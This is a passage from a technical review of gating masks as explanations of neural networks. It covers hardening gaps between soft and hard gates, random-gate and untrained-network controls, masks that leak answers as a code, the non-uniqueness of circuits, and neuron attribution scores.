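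Researchers still use these gates, but not always to get short lists. Zhuo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *BFHD*, used them to find which measurements in one clinical assessment can be translated into another. They wanted the longest list that met an accuracy requirement, so they rewarded open gates instead of penalising them. They set a stricter requirement in training than in evaluation to keep borderline measurements off the list. The length of a list from such gates depends on whether training rewards or penalises open gates, and how strongly, as well as on the data.

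### How hardening flips an answer

Hardening a gate changes its neuron's output by the distance the gate moves, multiplied by what the neuron would output with no gate. The effect on the network's answer is harder to predict.

For example, suppose a network with two neurons decides whether an image shows a 7 or a 1. Neuron A's gated output counts towards 7, neuron B's counts towards 1, and the network picks the digit with the larger total. The table shows two images and uses a cut-off of 0.5 to harden the gates.

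| Image | A: output, gate | B: output, gate | Soft totals | Soft answer | Hard totals | Hard answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 0.55 | 3, 0.45 | 1.10 vs 1.35 | 1 | 2 vs 0 | 7 |
| Second | 1, 0.90 | 10, 0.10 | 0.90 vs 1.00 | 1 | 1 vs 0 | 7 |

On the first image, both gates are near the cut-off, and hardening turns two almost equal gates into a 1 and a 0. On the second image, the gates are far from the cut-off, but the answer still flips because a gate of 0.1 lets a lot through when the neuron's output is large. A mask of (1, 0) would suggest that B played no part in either answer, even though B decided both before hardening.

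### Why soft accuracy can look near-perfect

SWAN, the method in Ale and colleagues' paper, shows how easy this problem is to overlook. It is designed mainly to save computation. Each neuron gets a gate p = σ(e), which counts as active if p reaches a cut-off, usually 0.5. In image networks, a gate can control a whole channel, a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image.

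Training penalises the sum of the gate values. An optional second penalty applies only when the average gate value exceeds a target that the user sets. Both penalties start after a delay and grow gradually, so the network can learn the task before its gates begin to close.

The main result is on MNIST, where the share of active neurons fell to 3% over 100 epochs while accuracy on the training and validation images stayed near 100%. Ale and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of the network's parameters are redundant for this task. That conclusion holds only if accuracy was measured with the other 97% of neurons switched off.

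Their own explanation of soft gates shows why this matters. With soft gates, every neuron still runs, and its output is only scaled down. Later layers often undo the scaling. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a channel's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. Suppose a channel takes the values 2, 4 and 6 on three images:

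| Gate | Values after the gate | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, with averages stored from the soft network | 0, 0, 0 | −2.45, −2.45, −2.45 |
| 0, with recomputed averages | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A gate of 0.1 counts as closed, but normalisation can restore the channel to the strength it would have with the gate fully open. The restoration is exact only if normalisation acts directly on the gated channel, or if all the gates in a layer shrink by the same factor.

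Something similar can happen without normalisation. If a gate falls from 0.8 to 0.08 and the neuron's outgoing weights grow tenfold, the network computes the same answers, but the penalty on that gate falls by 90% and the neuron is no longer listed as active. Unless something else keeps the weights small, training can therefore reduce the penalty on gate values by shortening the mask without simplifying the computation.

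The table also shows why SWAN needs a repair step after hardening. During training, batch normalisation stores the averages and spreads it will use at test time. Once the gates harden, these stored values are wrong, and a closed channel can pass on a constant −2.45 instead of zero. Ale and colleagues discard the stored values and compute new ones by running a set of images through the hardened network, without changing any weights. They expect this recalibration to matter most in designs with many normalisation layers, such as ResNet, and less in simpler ones such as VGG. Builders should report accuracy before and after recalibration, since a large difference would mean that the mask works only with the new values.

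The paper doesn't specify whether the MNIST accuracy was measured with soft or hard gates. Soft gates seem more likely because the figures come from epoch-by-epoch accuracy curves, and Ale and colleagues describe soft evaluation as a tool for that kind of monitoring. They also warn that soft evaluation doesn't measure the true effect of removing neurons.

However, the paper describes training with soft gates in one part and with hard gates and the straight-through estimator in another. If the MNIST run used hard gates throughout, its accuracy would be meaningful. The code is public, so someone could settle this by hardening the trained network and testing it. Until then, the 3% is the share of gates above a cut-off, and it doesn't establish that 3% of the neurons are enough.

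The evidence for SWAN is better on two larger image networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. Ale and colleagues removed the neurons whose gates were closed, so these results test hard gates. They report that accuracy stayed close to the original without further training, and exceeded 90% at extreme compression after five more epochs. The first result is more relevant to explanation because the extra epochs change the weights.

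In DynamicGate-MLP, Choi avoids some of the confusion by reporting both the average soft gate value and the share of gates that pass the cut-off, which can differ widely. With a cut-off of 0.5, a network whose gates are all 0.4 has an average usage of 40% but no neurons on, and raising every gate to 0.6 brings the average to only 60% but turns every neuron on. The penalty acts on the average, so anyone who uses it to set a usage budget still has to count the gates that pass the cut-off afterwards.

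### Hardening gaps in logic gate networks

The best measurements of hardening gaps come from unusual networks whose neurons are logic operations such as AND and OR. Each neuron takes two on/off inputs. Those inputs have four possible combinations, and an operation gives a 0 or a 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 operations. During training, a neuron computes all 16 and blends the results using learned weights that add up to 1. Hardening keeps only the operation with the largest weight.

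Suppose a neuron that chooses among 16 logic operations is 60% AND and 40% OR, and its inputs are 1 and 0. AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the soft output is 0.4. Hardening keeps only AND, and the output drops to 0. An ordinary gate chooses between two options instead of 16, but hardening can change its output in the same way.

*Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports that hardening typically reduces accuracy by about 3%. On CIFAR-10, the gap was larger in deeper networks. In a trained 12-layer network, 49.81% of the neurons still blended operations about as evenly as untrained neurons do, so choosing a single operation for one of them is close to guessing.

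Their solution combined Gumbel noise with the straight-through estimator. In each training run, every neuron used only the operation with the highest noisy score. This reduced the gap by 98% and left no undecided neurons. Yousefi and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the noise, which they argue steers training towards solutions that small changes don't disturb.

Kim (2026) tested this explanation in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward* by separating the two ingredients. The experiment used networks with six layers of 64,000 neurons and MNIST images with every pixel set to black or white. The gaps below are in percentage points of accuracy and were measured at a temperature of 2.

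| What each neuron computes in training | Largest gap during training | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A blend | 24 | 0.6 |
| A blend with Gumbel noise | 40 | 2.1 |
| One operation | 0 | 0 |
| One operation, chosen with Gumbel noise | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Noise made the gap larger when neurons computed blends, but when they computed a single operation, the gap almost vanished with or without noise. Kim concludes that the hard choice closes the gap. A blended neuron can work well by mixing operations that would each do badly alone, and hardening leaves only one of them. Yousefi and colleagues found that noise alone narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10, so noise may help in some settings. But both experiments support computing with hard choices during training, and Kim's is the cleaner test of why this works.

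The difference between the two columns matters for short experiments. Blended neurons had a small gap after 50,000 updates but a very large one earlier in training. At a temperature of 1, the gap for noisy blends peaked at about 17 points after some 5,000 updates. Someone who trains soft gates briefly, as in TauGate's single epoch of about 235 updates, can't assume that the gap has had time to close.

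The zero in the third row follows from the method's design. The network computes with one operation per neuron both during and after training, so hardening changes nothing. This removes the concern that the mask describes a different network from the trained one, but it doesn't make the network accurate. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained networks of up to 150 layers on the same principle.

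Noise can also make hard training fail. At a temperature of 0.05, the accuracy of Kim's noisy single-operation networks fell from about 98% to about 50%. Noise sometimes leads to a poor operation being selected early on, and at a low temperature nearly all of the gradient goes to that operation, which reinforces the mistake. Kim prevented this by starting with a high temperature and lowering it as the neurons settled on operations. The temperature affected only the gradient, so changing it didn't reopen the gap. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) uses a related method, with a low temperature for computing the answer and a high one for the gradient.

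Gaps can be much larger than 3%. *Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary on/off networks with three-valued ones, whose neurons can also output "unknown". Each three-valued neuron has 19,683 possible operations. Training represents these operations with a smooth formula, and hardening rounds the formula to the nearest valid operation. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after hardening.

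| Neurons | On/off: soft → hard | Three-valued: soft → hard |
|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 49.3% → 48.9% | 45.4% → 42.6% |
| 96,000 | 50.7% → 51.4% | 50.3% → 36.1% |
| 192,000 | 51.6% → 52.0% | 51.2% → 39.2% |
| 512,000 | 52.5% → 53.0% | 52.1% → 48.4% |

With 96,000 neurons, the two networks were almost equally accurate before hardening but differed by about 15 points afterwards. The small gains for on/off networks are probably noise, since the researchers measured hard accuracy on only 2,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. These networks had only four layers, which may explain why the on/off gaps are smaller than those in *Mind the Gap*.

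These figures don't apply directly to ordinary neurons, because logic neurons have no weights that could grow to compensate for a small gate, and their outputs never exceed 1. An ordinary neuron can output 10, so a gate of 0.1 still lets through a value of 1. The experiments still show that the gap depends on depth, size, training time and method, so a builder has to measure it for each network.

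### Confident gates can still harden badly

Gerlach (2026) proved in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that it isn't safe to skip the measurement, even when every gate is close to 0 or 1. The proof carries over easily to ordinary gates. Suppose 100 neurons each output 1, each has a gate of 0.02, and the correct total is 2. The soft network gets this right, because 100 × 0.02 = 2. But hardening closes every gate, so the total becomes 0. A mask with any two neurons on would give the correct total, but a cut-off applied to each gate separately can't produce one. With more neurons, the gates can be arbitrarily close to 0 and the error will still be 2.

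Gerlach also checked how well a neuron's confidence predicts the damage from hardening it, using image networks trained on CIFAR-10. The test hardened one neuron at a time and left the rest soft. Depending on the layer, the rank correlation between a neuron's indecision and the change in error ranged from 0.02 to 0.45, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ordering. A different score did much better, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.99. For an ordinary gate, the equivalent score would be:

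predicted change in error = gradient of the error with respect to the neuron's gated output × (hard output − soft output)

Training already computes the gradient, so the score takes little extra computation. It can help a builder find the neurons where hardening is most likely to do harm, but it doesn't account for the combined effect of hardening many neurons together.

The same experiments show that a zero gap is a poor goal by itself. In one small network, training with blends and hardening at the end gave 64.6% accuracy, while Kim's method, which has no gap from choosing operations, gave 63.3%. Hardening every neuron partway through and then training the rest of the network gave 66.4%. In a second small network design, the three methods gave 59.3%, 60.0% and 60.5%, in the same order. Hardening early seems to help because the rest of the network has time to adapt, but that adaptation would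 make it harder to tell whether a mask reveals how the network already worked or has changed how it works.

### What to report

A paper should first report accuracy with hard gates, measured on the same test images as the soft accuracy, and state the cut-off. If the network uses batch normalisation, the paper should report this accuracy with both the stored averages and the recomputed ones. It should also count the neurons that are on in this hardened network, so that a small count and a high accuracy can't come from two different versions.

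A soft network and its hard version can be equally accurate but give different answers. If each gets 900 of 1,000 images right and they never miss the same image, they agree on only 800, and the mask is the wrong explanation for a fifth of the soft network's answers. Builders should report how often the two networks agree on individual inputs. For a network trained with hard gates and no noise, the agreement should be 100%, and anything lower points to a mistake in the code. Comparing the output scores as well would catch changes too small to flip an answer.

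The third figure is the share of gates close to the cut-off, for example between 0.4 and 0.6. It shows how much the list depends on the cut-off. If 3% of gates are above 0.5 and another 10% are between 0.4 and 0.5, moving the cut-off to 0.4 more than quadruples the list. A histogram of all the gate values is better because it also shows gates such as 0.7, which is well above the cut-off but still raises the neuron's output by 43% when hardened to 1. When gates depend on the input, the histogram should cover many test inputs, because the same gate can be 0.99 for one image and 0.51 for the next.

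## Checking the mask against random gates, untrained networks and repeat runs

A mask can be hardened with no loss of accuracy and still reveal little about what the network learned. The weights may have adapted to the gates so well that almost any mask would have worked. Training a copy with random gates checks for this. Or the learning may have happened during the search for the mask, in which case repeating the search on an untrained network would also produce a good mask.

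### When the weights adapt to any mask

Suppose someone builds an untrained network with 100 hidden neurons, switches off 50 of them at random and trains the rest. The neurons start out interchangeable, so the remaining 50 will learn the task about as well as any other 50 would have. The mask correctly lists the neurons that the trained network uses, but because they were chosen at random, the choice carries no information about the task.

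Learned gates can end up in the same position if the weights train at the same time. The weights adjust to whatever the gates let through (co-adaptation), and they usually outnumber the gates by enough that they can make up for poorly chosen gates.

Aquino-Michaels (2026) calls this effect "routing absorption" in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*. The gates in this study act on attention entries, not neurons. Attention lets each token in a language model draw information from earlier tokens, and an attention entry sets how much one token draws from another. The main experiments used a model with about 31 million parameters that reads 512 tokens at a time. Its gates had 393,000 parameters, roughly one for every 80 in the model.

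The study measures perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 50 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equal to that of a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The model's perplexity was 37.32 without gates. The table shows its perplexity with soft gates, averaged over three seeds.

| Model's weights | Learned gates | Random gates |
|---|---|---|
| Trained together with the gates | 48.73 | 49.83 |
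| Trained without gates, then frozen | 37.29 | 46.86 |

When the weights were trained too, learning the gates improved perplexity by only 2.2% over fixed random gates, about 9% of the gap between random gates and no gates. With frozen weights, learned gates closed the whole gap, and 500 updates were enough to close almost all of it. The jointly trained gates had 50,000 updates. Removing them after training or replacing their scores with random noise had little effect.

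The frozen result is less impressive than it looks, though, because soft gates that let everything through would give back the original model's 37.32. A hard mask that keeps each token's 64 strongest entries scores 46.00, so the soft gates that reach 37.29 must let through a good deal more than 64 entries per token. Aquino-Michaels found better evidence that gates can learn to select in another run, which trained them to imitate the frozen model's own attention and then hardened them to keep 64 entries. These gates scored 48.83, closing about 94% of the gap between a random mask and the mask of strongest entries.

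The random gates also didn't recover in this model when the weights could adapt to them. They scored 46.86 on frozen weights and 49.83 on weights trained with them. The gap between learned and random gates shrank because the learned gates did much worse. That could be due to difficulty with joint training as much as to the weights compensating.

A test on a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, shows compensation more clearly. Aquino-Michaels put soft gates on all 28 layers and trained the attention weights in some of those layers for 5,000 updates.

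| Layers whose attention weights could train | Learned gates | Random gates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 | 11.0 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 | 6.9 |

Here the learned gates stay near 10 while the random ones improve a lot, as expected if the weights were making up for bad gates. The gap is still sizeable with eight trainable layers, the most the study tested. With gates on only one layer, learned and random gates both scored 8.80. But the same layer trained without gates scored 8.70, so a good gate had little room to improve the score.

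A model's adaptation to its soft gates can also make hardening much more harmful. Aquino-Michaels froze two models, one trained with learned soft gates and one trained without gates, then trained new gates to predict each model's 64 strongest entries per token. Both sets of gates predicted well, with F1 scores of 0.804 and 0.842 out of a maximum of 1. F1 penalizes both missed entries and wrongly included ones. With hard masks built from these predictions, the model trained without gates scored 48.6, while the model trained with soft gates scored a much worse 601.6.

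This compares two sets of weights, not learned and random gates. It also can't separate the effects of two changes, because the hard mask removed some entries and altered the relative strength of the others. Still, it shows that a mask can match its reference list closely and badly damage the model's performance, so a paper that reports only the match leaves out the more important measurement, which is how well the model performs with the mask applied.

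Using a new random mask every time the network runs might prevent adaptation, but in Aquino-Michaels's version the model apparently spread its attention more evenly to cope with the noise and lost much of its accuracy. Its perplexity was 78.19 without a mask and 104.43 with a fixed random one. Milder schemes, such as mixing masked and unmasked runs, remain untested.

None of these figures apply directly to neuron masks, because an attention layer uses the same weights at every position, whereas each neuron has its own. The control can easily be adapted by training another copy of the network with the same number of gates open in each layer, chosen at random. It matters most for methods such as SWAN, which trains gates and weights together, so the weights can adapt to the gates. TauGate and MIME kept the weights frozen. Cost is a poor reason to omit the control, since all of Aquino-Michaels's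 experiments together cost less than $150 in rented computing.

### Random routing in mixtures of experts

Earlier work on mixtures of experts had raised the same doubt. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the learned gating network with a lookup table that randomly assigned each token in the vocabulary to one of 64 experts before training. On Reddit discussions, the random table gave a perplexity of 23.22, compared with 23.65 for Switch, a standard learned method, and 24.90 for a model with no experts.

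Learned routing did win in some settings. With five expert layers of 16 experts each, Switch scored 23.00 and a fixed table scored 23.21 (lower is better). On Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 268,000 tokens, the scores were 31.76 and 32.32. Roller and colleagues suggest that learning matters more when there are few experts. These are 2021 models, and routers may have improved since, but Yoon and colleagues found in 2026 that Qwen3-30B-A3B's own choice of experts was rarely the best one, which suggests that learned routing still has room to improve.

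Another arbitrary rule, choosing the expert by a token's position in the text, gave 25.07, no better than having no experts. The random table, in contrast, always sends a given token to the same expert, which can then specialise in it. Tests of gates that depend on the input should therefore include two random controls, one that always gives the same input the same mask and one that draws a new mask each time, because the weights can adapt only to the first.

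Sending similar tokens to the same expert gave 23.90, clearly worse than the random table. Roller and colleagues suspect that similar tokens need the finest distinctions, so spreading them over different experts helps. If so, the routing that makes it easiest to describe what each expert does may not be the one that works best.

### When the search for the mask solves the task

The opposite problem arises when the weights contain nothing useful and all the useful information comes from the mask. For example, a network might have four neurons with random weights, each adding a positive or negative amount to a total. The network answers "7" if the total is positive and "1" if it is negative.

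| Neurons that are on | Total for an image of a 7 | Total for an image of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 |
| B | −1 | −3 |
| C | +1 | +2 |
| D | −3 | +1 |
| All four | −1 | +1 |
| A and B | +1 | −2 |

With the same weights, the network gets both images wrong when all four neurons are on and both right when the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). A larger network has enough possible masks to fit a whole set of images.

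Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) found that training a mask on random weights can produce a full-sized network that performs well. The random network that Williams and colleagues trained with masks is another example.

Such a mask is fine if everyone knows that the weights are random. But if someone searches a trained network for "the part that does X" and finds a mask that does X, it is a mistake to conclude that the network had such a part, because the search may have assembled it from unrelated pieces.

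*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) ran the control for this. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images, three of which followed a combined rule, such as one shape being both inside another and touching it. They then froze each network and searched for a mask over individual weights, rather than whole neurons, that could detect "inside" while ignoring "touching". If the network handles the two parts of the rule separately, keeping only the selected weights should preserve performance on "inside", and removing them should damage it more than performance on "touching".

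They repeated the search with the same settings on untrained networks. These also produced masks that did better on the target part of the rule than on the other part. In ResNet50, an image network, the kept weights from trained and untrained networks didn't differ significantly at the 5% level in any of six comparisons. With only three trained networks per task, the comparisons could have missed a real difference, but a good score for the kept weights was clearly weak evidence that they explained a computation.

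Removing the selected weights separated trained from untrained networks better. In untrained versions of ResNet50, removal reduced accuracy on both parts of the rule to chance. Trained ResNet50s differed significantly from the untrained ones in three of six comparisons, and BERT-Small, a small language model, did so in all four. The other three ResNet50 results, including both for the inside-and-touching rule, looked no different from a random network's. Without the untrained networks as a control, some of those three would have looked like evidence that the network splits up the task.

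### Answers hidden in the mask

A gating network adds another risk because it computes the mask from the input. It can compute the answer itself and encode it in the mask.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed this with masks on the input in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. One network, the selector, looked at an image of a handwritten digit and chose which pixels to reveal. Another, the predictor, named the digit from those pixels. The two networks were trained together. With a method called L2X and a limit of one pixel per image, the predictor was 96.0% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image.

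The position of a single pixel can serve as a code for a digit, even though the pixel can't show what the digit looks like. The selector recognises the digit and reveals, say, a pixel in the top left corner for every 7, and the predictor learns what that position means. Jethani and colleagues proved that the best solution reveals at most one feature of the input if the full input determines the answer, there are at least as many features as possible answers, and training penalises each revealed feature.

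The control is a separate evaluator trained on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. Random masks encode no information, so this evaluator can use only the visible pixels.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For L2X, accuracy fell almost to 10%, the rate expected from guessing. REAL-X, the researchers' own method, did best because it trains its predictor on random masks too, so the selector and predictor can't develop a code. An evaluator trained on the selector's masks would also learn the code and so fail to expose it. Retraining a network after applying a mask carries the same risk.

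A jointly trained selector can also leave out the input that matters most. In artificial data where one number determined which of the others affected the answer, REAL-X selected that number every time, while the other three methods selected it in 24–62% of cases. Their choice of the other numbers could reveal its value without including it. Jethani and colleagues compare this number to a blood test that tells a doctor whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. An explanation that lists only the scan omits the blood test that led the doctor to choose it.

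The value used to fill in a hidden input can itself become a signal. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a shop that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. A selector can replace the temperature with zero on every warm day, and the predictor learns that zero means "warm", so the temperature looks unimportant on those days. The paper instead replaces hidden temperatures with random draws from the temperatures in the data. The predictor can then detect a replacement only if it is unusual given the other inputs, which is much harder to learn.

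These studies mask inputs, but a gating network that masks hidden neurons can also encode the answer in its choice of mask, and it has far more masks to choose from. Roller and colleagues tested an extreme case in which they deliberately leaked the answer by choosing each expert according to the true next token. Perplexity fell from 24.90 without experts to 1.97. The choice of expert was the only leak, but a choice among 64 experts can convey up to 6 bits, and a perplexity of 24.90 corresponds to only about 4.6 bits of uncertainty per token. When they used another model's guess instead of the true next token, perplexity was 25.02. A gating network can therefore pass on an answer only if it can compute one, which is quite possible when its input is a whole image.

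In a network like this, the mask causes the answer but explains it badly, because the recognition happened in the gating network, which the list of neurons leaves out. A builder can check for this by adapting the separate evaluator. The builder trains a fresh copy of the later layers with random sets of neurons switched off, then gives it the outputs selected by the learned mask. If the fresh copy does much worse than the original later layers, the original layers may have been using the mask as a code.

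It isn't enough to show that someone can predict the answer from the mask, because gates carry a lot of information in honest networks too. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, split a ReLU network into paths, each of which runs from one input through one neuron per layer to the output. Ignoring biases, each path contributes:

input value × product of the weights along the path, if every neuron on the path is on, and 0 otherwise

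The network's output is the sum of its paths' contributions. A path's feature is the input value if the path is on and 0 if it is off. In experiments, these features held almost all the information in a trained network, and learning them improved accuracy on new data.

This result concerns a different kind of gate from the finding that learned gates hardly matter, so the two need not conflict. A ReLU neuron's gate depends on the same weights that do the calculation, so training can't adjust the two independently to make one compensate for the other. Path features also contain more than the mask does, because they include the input values. They are a poor explanation for a human reader, because a network the size of Ghasemlou's, with 784 pixels and two layers of 128 neurons, has about 12.8 million paths to each output.

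### Would another mask do as well?

Even if a mask passes all of these checks, many others might pass them too. Most networks have far too many masks to try them all, but in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to test every possibility. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections, that gave the right answer with everything else removed.

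They found 85 perfect circuits in that one network. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic operations such as AND and OR in about 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 readings. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The counts in these larger tests are, if anything, too low, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

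Part of this variety arises because circuits with the same neurons but different connections count as different circuits. Six hidden neurons allow only 2⁶ = 64 neuron masks, so some of the 85 circuits must use the same neurons and differ only in their connections. A neuron mask therefore has fewer possible alternatives than a circuit, but it doesn't show which connections carried out the computation.

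Networks that had to compute several logic operations at once had fewer valid readings, at least up to four operations, presumably because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also found ambiguity beyond toy logic, in a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone, only three neurons wide, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't resolve the ambiguity in their experiments either.

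In large networks, repeating a search with different random seeds gives a rough idea of the ambiguity. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for the weights GPT-2 Small needs to express a small set of related facts, such as "a house is a building". Removing the weights they found, about 1.4% of those searched, raised perplexity on the target facts by an average of 591 and barely affected other facts and general text. Removing the same number of random weights raised perplexity on the target facts by 24. By these measures, the masks worked well.

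But the masks from three seeds had little in common. Only about 3.7% of the weights that appeared in at least one mask appeared in all three.

| Masks compared | Share of listed weights found in all three |
|---|---|
| Weight masks, same facts, three seeds | 3.7% |
| Weight masks, three sets of facts, same seed | 3.6% |
| Neuron masks, same facts, three seeds | 34–44% |

The overlap is small but higher than chance. Three random masks of about this size, each holding 1.2% of the weights, would overlap by only about 0.005%. A more serious problem is that masks for the same facts were hardly more alike than masks for different facts (first two rows). Most of what the masks share may therefore reflect which parts of the model the search tends to pick, not where particular facts are.

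Neuron masks were much more repeatable but less precise. They removed about 5% of the weights searched and raised perplexity on unrelated WordNet facts by 22, compared with 8 for random neurons.

Repeatability can differ widely between tasks even within one network, so a single figure for a method can hide the difference. Lepori and colleagues ran their search three times for each of two parts of a rule in a trained ResNet50. The three masks for "inside" shared 96–99% of their weights, depending on the layer. The three for the part that depended on the number of shapes shared 13–52%.

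The overlap between masks for different tasks also needs to be compared with the overlap between repeat runs on the same task. TauGate's second-layer masks for upright and rotated digits overlapped by about half in one seed, but without repeat runs, nobody can tell whether rotation caused the difference. The repeats should search the same trained network. If someone retrains the network from new random weights, neuron 5 in one copy has no particular relation to neuron 5 in another, so a low overlap means nothing.

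### Different masks, same function

One could reply that these differences between masks don't matter much. Suppose neurons 3 and 40 are exact copies, and the network needs only one of them. If one search keeps neuron 3 and another keeps neuron 40, the masks don't overlap even though they pick out the same function. Méloux and colleagues discuss the more general view that an explanation may not need to be unique, as long as it lets people predict and control what the network does.

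The reply is reasonable, but it has to be tested on the particular network. The obvious test is to run the network under each mask on inputs that weren't used in the search and compare the answers input by input, as with the soft and hard versions of a network. Including unusual inputs, such as noisy or partly covered images, also helps. If neuron 40 also responds to some 8s, the two masks will agree on the other digits but may differ on 8s.

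The XOR networks show why the choice of inputs matters. Two on/off inputs allow only 16 possible functions, so a circuit that computed one of them at random would be right one time in 16. When Méloux and colleagues added noise to the training inputs, they found fewer perfect circuits but more readings in total.

Bayazit and colleagues removed the weights that all three of their masks shared, then the weights that appeared in at least one. The table shows the average rise in perplexity for three sets of facts.

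| Weights removed | Rise on target facts | Rise on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| One mask | 379 | 0.7 |
| Only those in all three masks | 8 | 3.7 |
| Those in any of the three masks | 1,984 | 45 |

Removing the weights that the masks shared did very little damage, although they made up only about 0.1% of the weights searched. If these weights were essential and the rest were not, removing them should have done most of the damage. The masks seem to be different ways of disrupting the same facts, which is a weaker claim than saying that each mask contains them. With neuron masks, removing the shared neurons raised perplexity by 64 on the target facts and by 3.5 on others, so in that case the overlap was more useful to report than any single mask.

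Two masks that agree on every input may still pick out different computations. For example, a network can compute XOR as "at least one input is on, but not both", or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas that fit within three steps. Any of them will predict the output, but explaining how the network reaches its answer requires ruling out the others, which a list of neurons can't do.

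### Which controls to run

The table gives the main controls and how to read them. Each comparison should use hard gates and masks of the same size in every layer.

| Control | If the result is similar | If the result is clearly different |
|---|---|---|
| Train the weights with random gates | The choice of neurons says little about the task | The learned gates do something the weights can't replace |
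| Freeze the trained weights and try random gates | The network tolerates many masks | The learned gates select something already in the weights |
| Repeat the search on an untrained network | The search can produce the result by itself | Training created what the mask depends on |
| Test the mask with later layers trained on random masks | The neurons that are on carry the information | The mask may be acting as a code |
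| Repeat the search with new seeds | The search is stable | Other masks may do as well, so compare their functions |
| Repeat the search for a different task | The mask reflects the method or the network in general | The mask is specific to the task, if repeat runs agree |

Later layers trained on random masks may do badly only because the task is harder, so a builder should also try them on random masks of the same size. An untrained network should go through the same search as the trained one, with as much tuning. Lepori and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen for the trained networks, which kept the comparison consistent but may have put the untrained networks at a disadvantage.

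To compare learned with random gates, it helps to report how much of the available improvement the learned gates achieved:

share achieved = (error with random gates − error with learned gates) / (error with random gates − error with no gates)

Aquino-Michaels's jointly trained gates score about 0.09 on this measure, while the frozen ones score 1.00. But soft gates that open everywhere would also score 1.00, so the comparison should use hard gates and masks of equal size.

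Three seeds are a bare minimum. Aquino-Michaels's learned gates beat the random ones by 1.10, but the learned gates' scores had a standard deviation of 0.60. Repeating a mask search on a frozen network usually takes much less compute than retraining the network, so it makes sense to start with the repeat runs and the untrained network. If the mask fails these checks, the controls that need more compute are unnecessary, though the mask may still be useful for saving computation.

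## From which neurons fired to how much each contributed

Even a mask that passes all of these checks leaves out the size and sign of each neuron's contribution. Attribution scores supply both by giving each neuron a positive or negative number for its share of an output. Several methods exist for calculating these scores, and their results can disagree even on a tiny network.

Take a network with one input, x, and three neurons:

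- P = ReLU(x)
- Q = ReLU(x − 1)
- R has the pre-activation z = 2P − 2Q and applies SiLU. Its output is the network's output, y.

With an input of 2, P is 2 and Q is 1, so z is 2 and y is 2 × σ(2) = 1.76. With an input of 0, P, Q and y are all 0.

### Direct contributions and gradients

The simplest score is the one used for the three-neuron example near the start:

direct contribution = activation × outgoing weight

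Here "activation" means the neuron's output. P's direct contribution is 2 × 2 = 4 and Q's is 1 × (−2) = −2. Both contributions are exact, but they sum to R's pre-activation of 2, not the network's output of 1.76. Direct contributions fully explain an output only if no activation function follows them.

A gradient takes the later layers into account:

gradient × activation = a × ∂y/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation and ∂y/∂a is the rate at which the output changes with a. SiLU's slope at z = 2 is 1.09, so P scores 2 × 2 × 1.09 = 4.36 and Q scores −2.18. The scores add up to 2.18, which is larger than the output because SiLU is steeper at z = 2 than it is on average between 0 and 2.

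The error can be much larger. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that depends entirely on it. A neuron can also get too much credit, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. If a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 1) and a is 1.01, the output is only 0.01, but gradient × activation gives a score of 1.01.

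### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the slope at one point with an average. It compares the actual input with a baseline, such as a black image. The same formula works for neurons if one treats their activations as the inputs:

integrated gradients = (a − a′) × average of ∂y/∂a on the straight line from the baseline to the actual values

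Here a′ is the neuron's baseline value. In the example, P rises from 0 to 2 as Q rises from 0 to 1. SiLU's average slope along the way is 1.76/2 = 0.88, so P's score is 3.52 and Q's is −1.76.

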